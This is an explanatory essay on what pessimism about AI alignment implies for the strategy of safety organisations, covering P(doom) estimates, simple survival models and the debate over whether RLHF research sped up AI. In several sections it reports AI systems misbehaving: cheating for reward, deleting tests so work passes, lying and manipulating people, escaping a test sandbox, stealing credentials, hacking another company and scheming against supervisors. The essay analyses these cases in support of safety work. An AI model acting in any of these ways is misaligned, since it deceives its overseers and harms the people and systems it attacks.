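# What pessimism about AI alignment implies for the strategy of AI safety organisations

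## The pessimistic view and the organisations that must respond to it

Pessimism about AI alignment is the belief that, on the present course, advanced AI will probably kill humanity or permanently disempower it, because nobody will learn in time how to make such systems safe. Some people who hold this belief run AI safety organisations, which try to prevent that outcome. Others who hold it, or come close to it, work at the companies building the technology or fund the people trying to restrain it. The belief affects what all of them should do next. For example, directors of a research institute who expect research to come too late have to decide whether to continue it, and donors who agree with them have to decide whether to keep funding it.

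For a long time, mostly specialists argued about this. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about both companies. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that millions of people then learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Researchers use the term P(doom) for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on that scale.

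### Capabilities, alignment and differential development

A system's capabilities are the things it can do, whether or not it does them safely. For example, a model that can find faults in a large computer program can use that skill to repair the program or to break into it.

Alignment means making a system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, if a programmer asks a model to make a faulty program pass its tests, an aligned model repairs the program. An equally capable but misaligned model may instead delete the tests, which also gets rid of the error messages.

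Differential development means advancing safety faster than dangerous capabilities, so that safety is ready first. A donor does this in a small way by funding a tool that catches deleted tests instead of funding a model that writes code faster.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet. A frontier company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is one that trains the most capable AI systems.

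### The argument in outline

The pessimist's case fits into three steps:

1. Frontier companies may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody knows a method that would make it safe.
3. Competition leaves little time to find one.

The first step depends on AI doing AI research. Once a system can do much of the work of building its successor, each generation may arrive sooner than the last. In *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, this process produces superintelligence in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments intervene. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, argued in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026 that AI will speed up AI research within a year or two. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that internal results had made him more confident that progress could extend to AI improving itself,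 according to the Financial Express article *‘AI could kill all humans’*. These claims don't establish when superintelligence will arrive, and someone who expects it in 2060 can accept the second step and still think there is time.

The pessimistic argument depends mostly on its second step. Developers train a modern system by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than by writing down its goals, and afterwards they try to find out what it has learned to pursue. In Christiano's account, this training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

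Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's researchers trained a model in an environment where it could exploit flaws in its reward system. In cyber evaluations, the model then broke out of a simulated sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete its task. That was a controlled experiment, but the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes a real case from the summer of 2026, in which a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. Christiano thinks the episode unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would. In his view, the main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and didn't aim to take over completely.

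Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says that the risk from today's models is low, but that researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and are not clearly on track to get one. These statements are compatible, and much of the disagreement is about what happens between today's models and superintelligence. Scott Alexander, who had a small part in writing *AI 2040*, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that present systems are slightly misaligned but that people can still easily get useful work out of them. He thinks this may gradually get worse as systems get better at coherent scheming and gain options unlike anything in their training. So a crux of the second step is whether methods that mostly work now will keep working when the system is cleverer than its supervisors, which nobody can test directly before such a system exists.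 (A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change the decision resting on it.)

Coxon's warning was largely about the third step. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" (quoted in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, International Business Times Australia). A company that slows down alone may simply hand the lead to a rival. Governments have the same problem with each other, which is why the AI Futures Project built its plan around an agreement between the United States and China.

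If all three steps hold, the feared result is what Christiano calls an AI takeover. AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be about as effective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or shortly after, but his definition does not require any deaths.

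### Plausible, probable, inevitable

People use the word "doomer" for holders of three different beliefs, and the difference matters a great deal for strategy.

The mildest pessimistic view is that catastrophe is plausible enough to justify real sacrifices to prevent it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind current AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". Someone can hold this view and still expect things to turn out well.

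The pessimistic view, strictly speaking, is that catastrophe is probable. Nate Soares holds this view, and in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* he described the death of every human being as the most likely outcome. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long known for alignment research.

Hardly anyone in the field holds the last belief, that catastrophe is inevitable. Soares said "I don't think it's inevitable" in an October 2026 interview, which International Business Times UK covered in *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*.

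Readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, tend to overlook the "if" in the title and take the book to mean that catastrophe is inevitable. To use invented numbers, a person might be 95 per cent sure of catastrophe if companies build superintelligence by present methods, and think there is a 60 per cent chance that they will. Leaving other routes to catastrophe aside, that person's P(doom) is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57 per cent. An organisation with this view would still have decisions to make, as it would not if it thought catastrophe inevitable, because it could try to reduce the chance that companies build superintelligence this way.

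### What people estimate

A P(doom) estimate means little unless the reader knows which event it covers, by when, and on what condition. The oldest figures in the table below come from *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey that a MIRI employee ran in about 2021. Five of the 44 respondents gave MIRI as their employer, which is a small sample, and their answers are now dated.

The much lower figures in the last row come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of a standing panel of AI experts. The AI Futures Project's estimate is as reported by ITmedia, a Japanese technology news publisher, in its account of *AI 2040*.

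| Whose estimate | When | Event | Horizon and condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five MIRI staff, in *Existential risk from AI survey results* | about 2021 | The future turns out drastically worse than it could have been, because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended | No date | 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98% |
| Soares, in International Business Times UK | October 2026 | Human extinction | Within a decade | Above 50% |
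| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | If developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | "Coin flip" |
| AI Futures Project, in ITmedia | July 2026 | Human extinction | No date; given in a passage on an unchecked race | 10–30% |
| Hubinger, in Financial Express | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow / rapid | 2% / 10% |

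Some of the spread arises because people are answering different questions, since extinction is a narrower event than takeover. The AI Futures Project's 10 to 30 per cent is well below the 70 per cent that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave in 2023 for "AI doom", a figure that If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lists in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. But the project's figure covers only extinction and leaves out worlds in which people survive without power, which also concern the project. Christiano's estimate of even odds depends on a condition that he hopes nobody will meet. He expects the risk to be lower in practice, but still "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses.

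Survey answers also depend on how the question is asked. In the MIRI employee's survey, the median across all respondents was 30 per cent. Another team put a similar question to an overlapping set of organisations at around the same time and got a median of 10 per cent, although its question also counted deliberate misuse of AI. Its respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10 per cent and two above 90 per cent. Only one respondent named MIRI as an employer.

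Definitions and wording do not explain the gap with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, though. The institute asked about a less extreme event than extinction, and even assuming rapid progress, its median expert gave a 1 per cent chance by 2030 and 5 per cent by 2050. Soares gives extinction more than ten times the 2050 figure, in less than half the time. AI researchers at large are also well below him. In a 2023 survey described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median respondent gave about a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, or 10 per cent under one version of the question. A board that adopts the pessimistic view should be aware that it is a minority position among people who know the subject.

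Christiano says that any such figure is a subjective opinion and that no quantitative model or reference class supports his own. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Her objection applies more to the percentages than to the three steps, since researchers can at least test whether today's training methods produce cheating. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, argued that making a virus takes the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and that one part out of place ruins the whole. That is a good reason to doubt quick extinction by engineered plague, but a weaker reason to doubt a takeover, which could happen without one.

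### Who has to decide

Pessimism affects research institutes most directly, because they exist to find an alignment method that pessimists expect nobody to find in time. The Alignment Research Center works on a theoretical fallback in case today's alignment methods fail completely. MIRI was a research institute for most of its history but has since turned to policy and public campaigning.

Policy and campaign groups try to change what governments and the public do. The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios and recommendations. Evitable, another nonprofit, is led by David Krueger and works on society-wide risks from AI. Such groups can change their demands quickly, but they depend on others to carry them out.

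Funders include foundations, individual donors and the people who advise them. Alexander, for example, mentions recommending grants to organisations that are developing the data-centre monitoring technology an international agreement on AI would need. Funders do no research or lobbying themselves, but their choices determine which other organisations can afford to act on their beliefs.

Safety teams inside frontier companies are in the strangest position. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, yet he works for a company that is trying to build more powerful AI. Coxon had similar fears and left. The categories also overlap, because Christiano runs an independent institute and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

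Organisations that are pessimistic about alignment must first turn that estimate into a plan by deciding whether a bad outlook makes long shots more or less worth trying. Those doing technical work must then consider how much harm it does by bringing dangerous AI sooner. If that harm is great, an organisation must choose between publishing its results, keeping them private and stopping the work. If it continues, it needs a reason that is consistent with its own pessimism.

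Safety organisations also have to decide whether to back a slowdown, meaning any deliberate restraint on AI development, either as a temporary pause or as an open-ended halt. An institute that backs one may have to become a campaigning organisation, with different staff and skills. It must settle whether its people should work inside the frontier companies, cooperate with them from outside or keep away. Funders have to divide their money among people who share the pessimism but disagree about the remedy. The AI Futures Project wants governments to delay superintelligence until 2040 and to keep using AI in the meantime, while Soares wants them to halt the training of general-purpose systems.

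## Working out what a pessimistic estimate implies for a plan

A board can't choose a strategy from P(doom) alone. The number combines several beliefs, and two people can reach the same number from beliefs that call for opposite plans. To work out what its pessimism implies, the board has to examine those beliefs separately.

### Equal pessimism, different plans

One simple way to do this is to separate the chance of a long slowdown from the chances of surviving with and without one. Let T be the chance that the world holds AI development back for a long time. Let a1 be the chance that humanity survives if that happens, and a0 the chance that it survives if that doesn't happen. Surviving here means escaping permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so P(survival) is just 1 − P(doom). The slowdown either happens or it doesn't, which gives:

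P(survival) = T·a1 + (1 − T)·a0

Two hypothetical pessimists, Anna and Ben, both give humanity a 2 per cent chance without a slowdown. Anna thinks a long slowdown would raise that to 50 per cent, but she sees only a 10 per cent chance of getting one. Ben sees a 60 per cent chance that governments will manage a slowdown, but he thinks alignment is so hard that the extra time would raise humanity's chance to only 10 per cent.

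- Anna: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.068
- Ben: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.068

Both have a P(doom) of 93.2 per cent and would seem to agree completely in a survey, but they should do different things. Raising T by one percentage point makes a slowdown one point more likely, which adds a1 − a0 percentage points to the probability of survival. Raising a1 by one point helps only if the slowdown happens, so it adds T points, and raising a0 by one point helps only if there is no slowdown, so it adds 1 − T.

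| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| P(survival) | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Points of survival from one more point of T | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Points of survival from one more point of a1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Points of survival from one more point of a0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Raising T by one point helps Anna almost five times as much as raising a1 by one point, so she has a reason to campaign for a slowdown. Ben already expects a slowdown, and he gains more than seven times as much from a one-point rise in a1 as from the same rise in T, so he has a reason to fund research that would be useful during the slowdown.

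The bottom row is awkward for Anna, though, because her largest gain per point comes from raising a0, that is, from safety methods that would work without any slowdown. She might still prefer to campaign, because raising a0 from 2 to 3 per cent means making unrestrained development 50 per cent more likely to end well, and she may doubt that any affordable project could do that. So she needs to know what each point costs as well as how much she gains from it.

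Suppose a grant of $10 million could buy either a campaign that raises T by half a point, or a research programme that raises a1 by one point and a0 by a tenth of a point. (These figures are invented, and a real board would have to put in its own guesses.) For Anna, the campaign adds 0.24 points of survival and the research adds 0.19, so she should fund the campaign. For Ben, the campaign adds 0.04 and the research 0.64, so he should fund the research. Anna should switch to research if the campaign would raise T by less than about 0.4 points, while Ben should switch to the campaign only if it would raise T by more than 8. Since a small error about the campaign's effect could change Anna's choice but not Ben's, she should spend more effort finding out what campaigns achieve.

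The gains also change with the situation. If other people's campaigns raised Anna's T from 10 to 30 per cent, a point of a1 would be worth three times as much to her as before, and she might do well to move money into research. The formula also doesn't guarantee that a slowdown helps. Someone who thinks governments would handle AI worse than companies do has an a1 below a0, so every extra point of T lowers their estimate of the chance of survival, however high their P(doom) is.

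Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, has published estimates that roughly fit the formula. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he sorted possible futures by how hard the world tries to prevent an AI takeover. He put the risk of takeover at about 7 per cent under a strong international agreement with a slowdown (Plan A), and at about 45 per cent in something like today's world, where a small team in each company works on safety with limited resources (Plan D). His estimate was 75 per cent if nobody makes a serious effort (Plan E). If we treat every future short of Plan A as Plan D, a1 is 0.93 and a0 is 0.55, so each extra point of T adds 0.38 points to the chance of survival.

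People draw different conclusions from these figures. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the drop from 45 to 7 per cent as evidence that political will matters most. Greenblatt himself recommends working mainly on Plan D and the slightly better-resourced Plan C, which depend on staff and leaders inside the AI companies. Both positions are consistent with the risk figures, because the figures leave out how likely each future is and how hard it is to change that likelihood. If T were 10 per cent, raising a0 by one point would raise the chance of survival by 0.9 points. Campaigning would then beat work inside the companies only if the resources needed to raise a0 by one point could instead raise T by about 2.4 points.

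### Four survival stories

The formula also groups together quite different ways of surviving. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes four of them. The paper uses "extremely powerful" AI to mean systems capable of threatening humanity's survival.

| Story | How humanity survives | Main difficulty | Response it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Recent progress, money and talent all suggest that development will continue | Very little on extinction; work on lesser harms, such as misinformation |
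| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research towards extremely powerful AI | Each developer gains by continuing, while everyone shares the risk | Use AI accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity | People and AI systems may compete for resources and control | Alignment research; good treatment of AI systems, perhaps including rights |
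| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that aim to destroy humanity | Small chances of failure accumulate | Tools for monitoring AI systems and shutting them down |

In the formula, a cultural plateau is an extreme form of the slowdown in T, while alignment and oversight make up most of a1 and a0. A technical plateau would raise both a1 and a0, but safety organisations can do little to bring one about.

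Some of these responses conflict. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They argue that preventing accidents can have a hidden downside, since a bad accident might have led to a ban. They suggest that people who put their hopes in a ban should work on "accident leveraging", or raising the chance that an accident or near miss leads to one. Such people may also have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for damage afterwards over licensing before release, because licensing prevents more accidents.

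This is a risky argument to act on. Cappelen and colleagues concede that preventing any particular accident avoids its direct harm and may barely change the odds of a ban. The history they cite is also mixed. Nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build, but governments have not banned cars, which kill over a million people a year, or polluting devices in general, though air pollution kills about 7 million. A board that let a preventable disaster happen would be accepting certain deaths for a speculative political gain. It can instead draft legislation and build alliances in advance, to use after accidents that happen anyway.

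The philosophers calculate P(doom) by multiplying together the chances that each of the four stories fails, given that the ones before it have failed. Someone who gives each story a 50 per cent chance gets a P(doom) of 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. A pessimist who gives each story 10 per cent gets 0.9⁴, about 66 per cent, and a strong optimist who gives each 90 per cent gets 0.01 per cent. The paper mistakenly describes the gap between the optimist and the pessimist as a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of survival. That figure is the ratio of their chances of doom, while their chances of survival, 99.99 and 34.39 per cent, differ by a factor of about three.

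The same multiplication can help with priorities. If a project makes one story a percentage point less likely to fail, the fall in P(doom), in percentage points, is P(doom) divided by that story's chance of failure. One character in the paper gives a technical plateau a 5 per cent chance of success, a ban 30 per cent, alignment 20 per cent and oversight 10 per cent, for a P(doom) of 47.88 per cent. For this character, an extra point on the ban lowers P(doom) by 0.68 points, compared with 0.60 for alignment and 0.53 for oversight. The ban is only narrowly ahead, so work on oversight could easily be the better choice if improving it takes much less money and effort than improving the odds of a ban.

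Boards should be careful about borrowing the paper's doubts about oversight, because the paper is about survival over a few thousand years, and even tiny risks add up over that long. A one-in-a-thousand risk each year leaves only about a 14 per cent chance of lasting 2,000 years, but a 98 per cent chance of lasting 20. Those might be very good odds for an organisation trying to get through the next two decades.

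### How much the exact figure matters

If the same P(doom) can support opposite plans, organisations might be wasting their time by arguing over it. *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy*, an online post, makes this case. Even a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century would exceed the post's estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, so AI would still be the top priority. The post also argues that people should quickly try as many promising projects as they can, whether P(doom) is 1 or 99 per cent, and challenges readers to name a project that they would fund at one end of that range but not the other.

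An open-ended halt to AI development seems to be such a project. If P(doom) without a halt is 1 per cent, a halt can lower it by at most one percentage point, and people go without whatever medicine and wealth AI would have brought them. If P(doom) is 90 per cent, a halt could lower it by up to 90 points, with the same loss of benefits. Someone could reasonably oppose a halt at the lower estimate and campaign for one at the higher.

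A commenter on the post who works on prioritisation would rather have robust, widely credible estimates than billions of dollars of spending on risk reduction. The commenter argued that such estimates are used to set budgets across causes and can also show whether an action helps or harms. For example, a government deciding whether to race for advanced AI has to compare the risk that its own system causes a catastrophe with the risk that a rival builds one first and misuses it. Suppose it thinks racing prevents harm equivalent to a 5 per cent chance of extinction. It should then race if doing so adds 2 points to P(doom), but not if it adds 20.

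So the rough size of P(doom) matters a good deal, at least for the most drastic policies, but its precise value matters much less. An organisation that has narrowed its estimate from 60 to 90 per cent down to about 78 per cent has learned almost nothing about what to fund, and could have spent that effort estimating T, a1 and the cost of changing them.

Even if everybody accepted a precise P(doom), the best plan would still depend on what people value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view) and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence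 and 400 with it if it goes well. Developing it with an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone would then give them 0.2 × 400 = 80 years on average, twice what they would get without it.

Most people who run organisations to prevent extinction also care about future generations, so they would lose far more in that gamble than this calculation includes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* explicitly leaves out the perspective of someone trying to minimise existential risk, so it doesn't imply that they should hurry. But it shows that someone else could accept their P(doom) and still oppose delay.

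### Death with dignity

Very low chances of survival also make it harder to stay motivated. On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay known as "Death with Dignity", in which he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that its chance of survival was close to zero. Doubling a chance that small leaves it close to zero, so people who judge their work by whether humanity will probably survive may see no reason to continue. Yudkowsky suggested that they instead try to help humanity "die with dignity", with dignity measured in log-odds of survival.

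The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. On this scale, small probabilities are spread far apart:

| Change in P(survival) | Percentage points gained | Natural log-odds gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.04 |
| 1% to 10% | 9 | 2.40 |
| 90% to 99% | 9 | 2.40 |

Measured in log-odds, raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent counts for more than seventeen times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent. Yet with eight billion people alive, each one-point increase saves 80 million lives in expectation. Log-odds are therefore a poor measure of how much good a project does, and a funder who used them to choose between AI and another threat with a different starting probability could waste a lot of money.

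(The lower half of the table clears up a mistake in the debate about precise estimates. A defender of the view that they matter little claimed that cutting P(doom) from 10 to 1 per cent and cutting it from 99 to 90 per cent both make the future ten times better in expectation. Only the cut from 99 to 90 per cent does, because it raises survival from 1 to 10 per cent. The other raises survival from 90 to 99 per cent, a factor of 1.1. The two cuts are equal in points and in log-odds.)

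An organisation comparing its own projects doesn't face this problem, because it has one estimate of P(survival) at any time, and the project that adds the most percentage points also adds the most log-odds. The log-odds scale helps by giving people a score they can see change. One commenter defending Yudkowsky's approach argued that someone who sees a 0 per cent chance of survival under both of two plans may still be able to tell which is more dignified, and so choose the better one.

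Log-odds also help show whether a bad outlook makes long shots more worthwhile. If a given amount of work always raises the log-odds of survival by the same amount, it adds most to the probability of survival when the chances are about even, and the same work becomes less valuable as the outlook worsens from there. An increase of 0.1 in log-odds adds 2.5 percentage points at 50 per cent, but only about 0.1 points at 1 per cent. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought the chances were around 50 per cent, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

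But the assumption doesn't always hold. Anna gives humanity only a 6.8 per cent chance of survival, yet she thinks an extra point of T would add almost half a point to it, because survival depends mostly on one missing thing, a long slowdown. If someone with the same estimate thinks a dozen things all have to go right, fixing one of them adds much less. So a board can't tell from the total chance of survival alone whether long shots are worth trying.

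The rest of Yudkowsky's essay was largely a warning about self-deception. A researcher with an unpromising scheme may reason that everyone is dead anyway if it can't work, so they should act as if it will. Yudkowsky thought that people who reason like this usually make another such assumption whenever they meet an unwelcome fact, and soon they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't real. He thought that if humanity did survive, it would be because something unexpectedly went well and people who had kept facing the facts were ready to use it.

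### Playing to your outs

The title of Yudkowsky's essay put some people off. Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, found it depressing and pointed out that "death with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill patients ending their own lives. He also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after repeatedly hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail.

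Ladish took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly and tries to limit the damage will usually lose slowly. A good player works out which cards, called "outs", could still win the game, and plays so that drawing one of them would be enough. Ladish says his strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differs. He says he doesn't currently know of any outs, so for him playing to them mostly means searching for them by looking for alignment methods that might work, finding talented researchers and exploring ways to gain time.

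Several readers objected to the comparison because Magic players know what is in their decks, whereas nobody has a list of the ways humanity could survive. People who play to the outs they have thought of may ruin others they haven't noticed. Another reader worried that a hundred people doing this without shared leadership would get in each other's way. One more pointed out that if an out is just "things turn out less bad than I expect", ordinary sensible play is better than a desperate gamble.

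These objections are good reasons to be careful with the slogan, but they apply less to what Ladish is doing, which is working on things that many different outs might require. For example, a team that can run large experiments and keep the results private would be useful if someone found a promising alignment method, or if a government needed to test a dangerous model. An organisation can build such a team without guessing which out will happen.

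### Common planning errors

Anna puts the chance of survival at 6.8 per cent, and her hypothetical $10 million campaign raises it by 0.24 percentage points. That increase is worth about 19 million lives in expectation, which few charities could match for the money, even though it sounds negligible next to a P(doom) of 93.2 per cent. People who round a small chance of survival down to zero, and plan as if catastrophe were inevitable, would overlook this benefit.

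Other people make the opposite mistake and rely on many hopeful conditions without multiplying their probabilities. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, published in 2026, lists eight conditions on which Google's safety plan of April 2025 depends. If each independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, all eight would have about a 43 per cent chance of holding together. At 80 per cent each, the chance would be about 17 per cent. The post recommends plans with several routes to success, so that one route can work when the assumptions behind another fail. If three independent routes each have a 30 per cent chance of working, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one works. Real routes are rarely independent, though, because the same political crisis or scientific surprise can make several fail at once.

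Ladish defends starting on one necessary part of a plan even when the other parts look unlikely. This is not in itself a mistake, as long as the value of the work is discounted by the chance that the other parts happen. Suppose Anna funds research that would raise a1 by 10 points if companies adopt it (30 per cent), it still works on superintelligence (20 per cent) and the slowdown happens (10 per cent). She should value it at 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.06 points. It may still be worth funding at a low enough price, but if she assumes all three conditions will hold and values it at 10 points, she will overestimate its value by a factor of more than 160.

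Even people who will probably die have something to lose, namely their remaining chance of survival, so a high risk doesn't make every drastic act worth trying. Thinking that it does is the most dangerous error. Suppose Anna considers faking an AI accident to frighten governments into a slowdown. (Cappelen and colleagues mention faked accidents as one way a ban could come about, but don't recommend them.) She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it works and raises T by 10 points, and a 50 per cent chance that journalists expose it and T falls by 3 points. On average, T falls by 1 point and the chance of survival falls by 0.48 points.

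Yudkowsky and Ladish both reject reckless plans, mainly because they almost never work. A reader of Ladish's post objected that this overlooks how much easier it is to do enormous damage than to solve the problem, so a slogan that inspires hundreds of people to do useful work could still do net harm if it pushed a handful towards violence. Ladish called the concern legitimate, but said that people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. Aum's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway still killed more than a dozen people.

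Yudkowsky stressed that lying also damages trust. People who want to prevent a catastrophe need others to believe them when they say that something has gone wrong or that a safety method works. If one organisation fakes an accident and journalists find out, governments will have reason to doubt the next warning from any other safety organisation, even if it is true.

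## Judging whether safety research speeds up AI

Research that makes AI safer can also make it more useful. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, but it also turns an erratic research system into a product people will pay for. The money helps build a more capable model. If this brings dangerous AI closer, the research does harm by shortening the time left to prepare. People who think humanity is already running out of time have the most reason to worry about this harm.

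### A test for a research programme

A board can compare a programme's benefit with its acceleration cost by putting both in percentage points of survival. Leaving its price aside, the programme is worth running if:

gain in survival > months of acceleration × survival lost per month × share of the acceleration that would not have happened anyway

Suppose a programme brings dangerous AI one week (0.23 months) closer, and each lost month lowers the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points. The acceleration then lowers that chance by 0.046 points, which is still about 3.7 million lives in expectation. If four fifths of the acceleration would have happened anyway, the programme is responsible for only a fifth of that reduction, or about 0.009 points.

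Anna, the hypothetical pessimist who thinks a long slowdown would help a great deal, valued one long-shot research programme at 0.06 points. The programme still passes the test if it brings dangerous AI one week closer. If it brings dangerous AI two weeks closer, the harm is 0.092 points and the programme fails, unless more than a third of the acceleration would have happened anyway.

All four inputs are guesses, but a board can make some of them less arbitrary. It can use its own beliefs about a slowdown to estimate roughly how much each month of acceleration lowers the chance of survival. Anna thinks a long slowdown would add 48 points to that chance, which is 0.2 points a month if "long" means 20 years. Ben thinks the same slowdown would add only 8 points, or about 0.03 a month, so he can tolerate six times as much acceleration as Anna for the same benefit. Both figures are averages, and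 a month just before the first dangerous systems may matter far more than a month today.

The amount of acceleration is easier to argue about, because there is evidence such as investment and sales, but it's also easy to exaggerate. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that a small early gain in capabilities has large effects later, because progress is roughly exponential until a line of research runs out. This is truer of how capable AI is at a given time than of when it reaches a given level. Suppose capabilities double every six months and a new method gives a one-off improvement of 5 per cent. The gap between capabilities with and without the method widens with every doubling, but AI reaches any given level only about 13 days sooner, whether that level is one year away or ten. The date moves further only if the method also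 speeds up later progress, for instance by attracting investors.

The share that would have happened anyway is the easiest input to misuse. A reader commenting on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research, described a kind of "accounting fraud" in which people take credit for the good effects of their work but assume that the bad effects would have happened without them. If rivals would have done four fifths of the same research, they would also have produced four fifths of its safety benefit. Anna's 0.06 points then shrink to 0.012, just as the harm shrinks from 0.046 to 0.009, so the discount doesn't change whether the programme passes. The discount helps the programme pass only when other people would have produced the capability without the safety benefit. For example, a company might have built a better coding assistant anyway, but not studied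 when the assistant cheats.

### From RLHF to ChatGPT

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score a sample of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The main alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate examples of good answers. Much of the dispute is about how much worse that alternative would have been.

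Paul Christiano began working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017. He expected it to fail eventually, because people can't reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand. He wanted to get a basic version working so that researchers could improve on it, for example by having AI systems help the human judges. In the first experiments, agents learned simple behaviours in toy environments. By 2019 a team under Geoffrey Irving had applied the method to language models, and Christiano later took over the team. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

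OpenAI then used RLHF to make GPT-3, its large language model, follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. Around the same time, John Schulman's team built WebGPT, a version that could look things up online. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers Schulman presenting WebGPT as alignment work, arguing roughly that a model that can check facts will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. According to Ngo, ChatGPT used ideas from InstructGPT and much of WebGPT's code, and someone on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". The team kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing.

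OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application they knew of. Ngo counts the launch among the events that have most accelerated AI, because it drew many billions of dollars into the field.

Alignment research also gave people a reason to build larger models. Dario Amodei, who then led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, pushed to scale up GPT-2 and GPT-3, arguing partly that researchers needed a model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving recalled that the team struggled to get language models to obey instructions and then decided to make the models stronger. Ngo's understanding is that Christiano opposed this. A board estimating how much a research agenda would speed up AI should therefore count the models the agenda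 requires as well as the methods it produces.

### The dispute over RLHF's effects

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, rejected the arguments that his work had done more harm than good. He argued that safety research should account for only a small part of progress in capabilities, because few people do it, they aren't trying to speed AI up, and returns diminish when many people work on the same problem. He later added a "wild" guess that he had been among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten, and that he had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

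Christiano also thought other people would have developed RLHF. He pointed out that Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect even if OpenAI had used supervised training on good dialogues instead.

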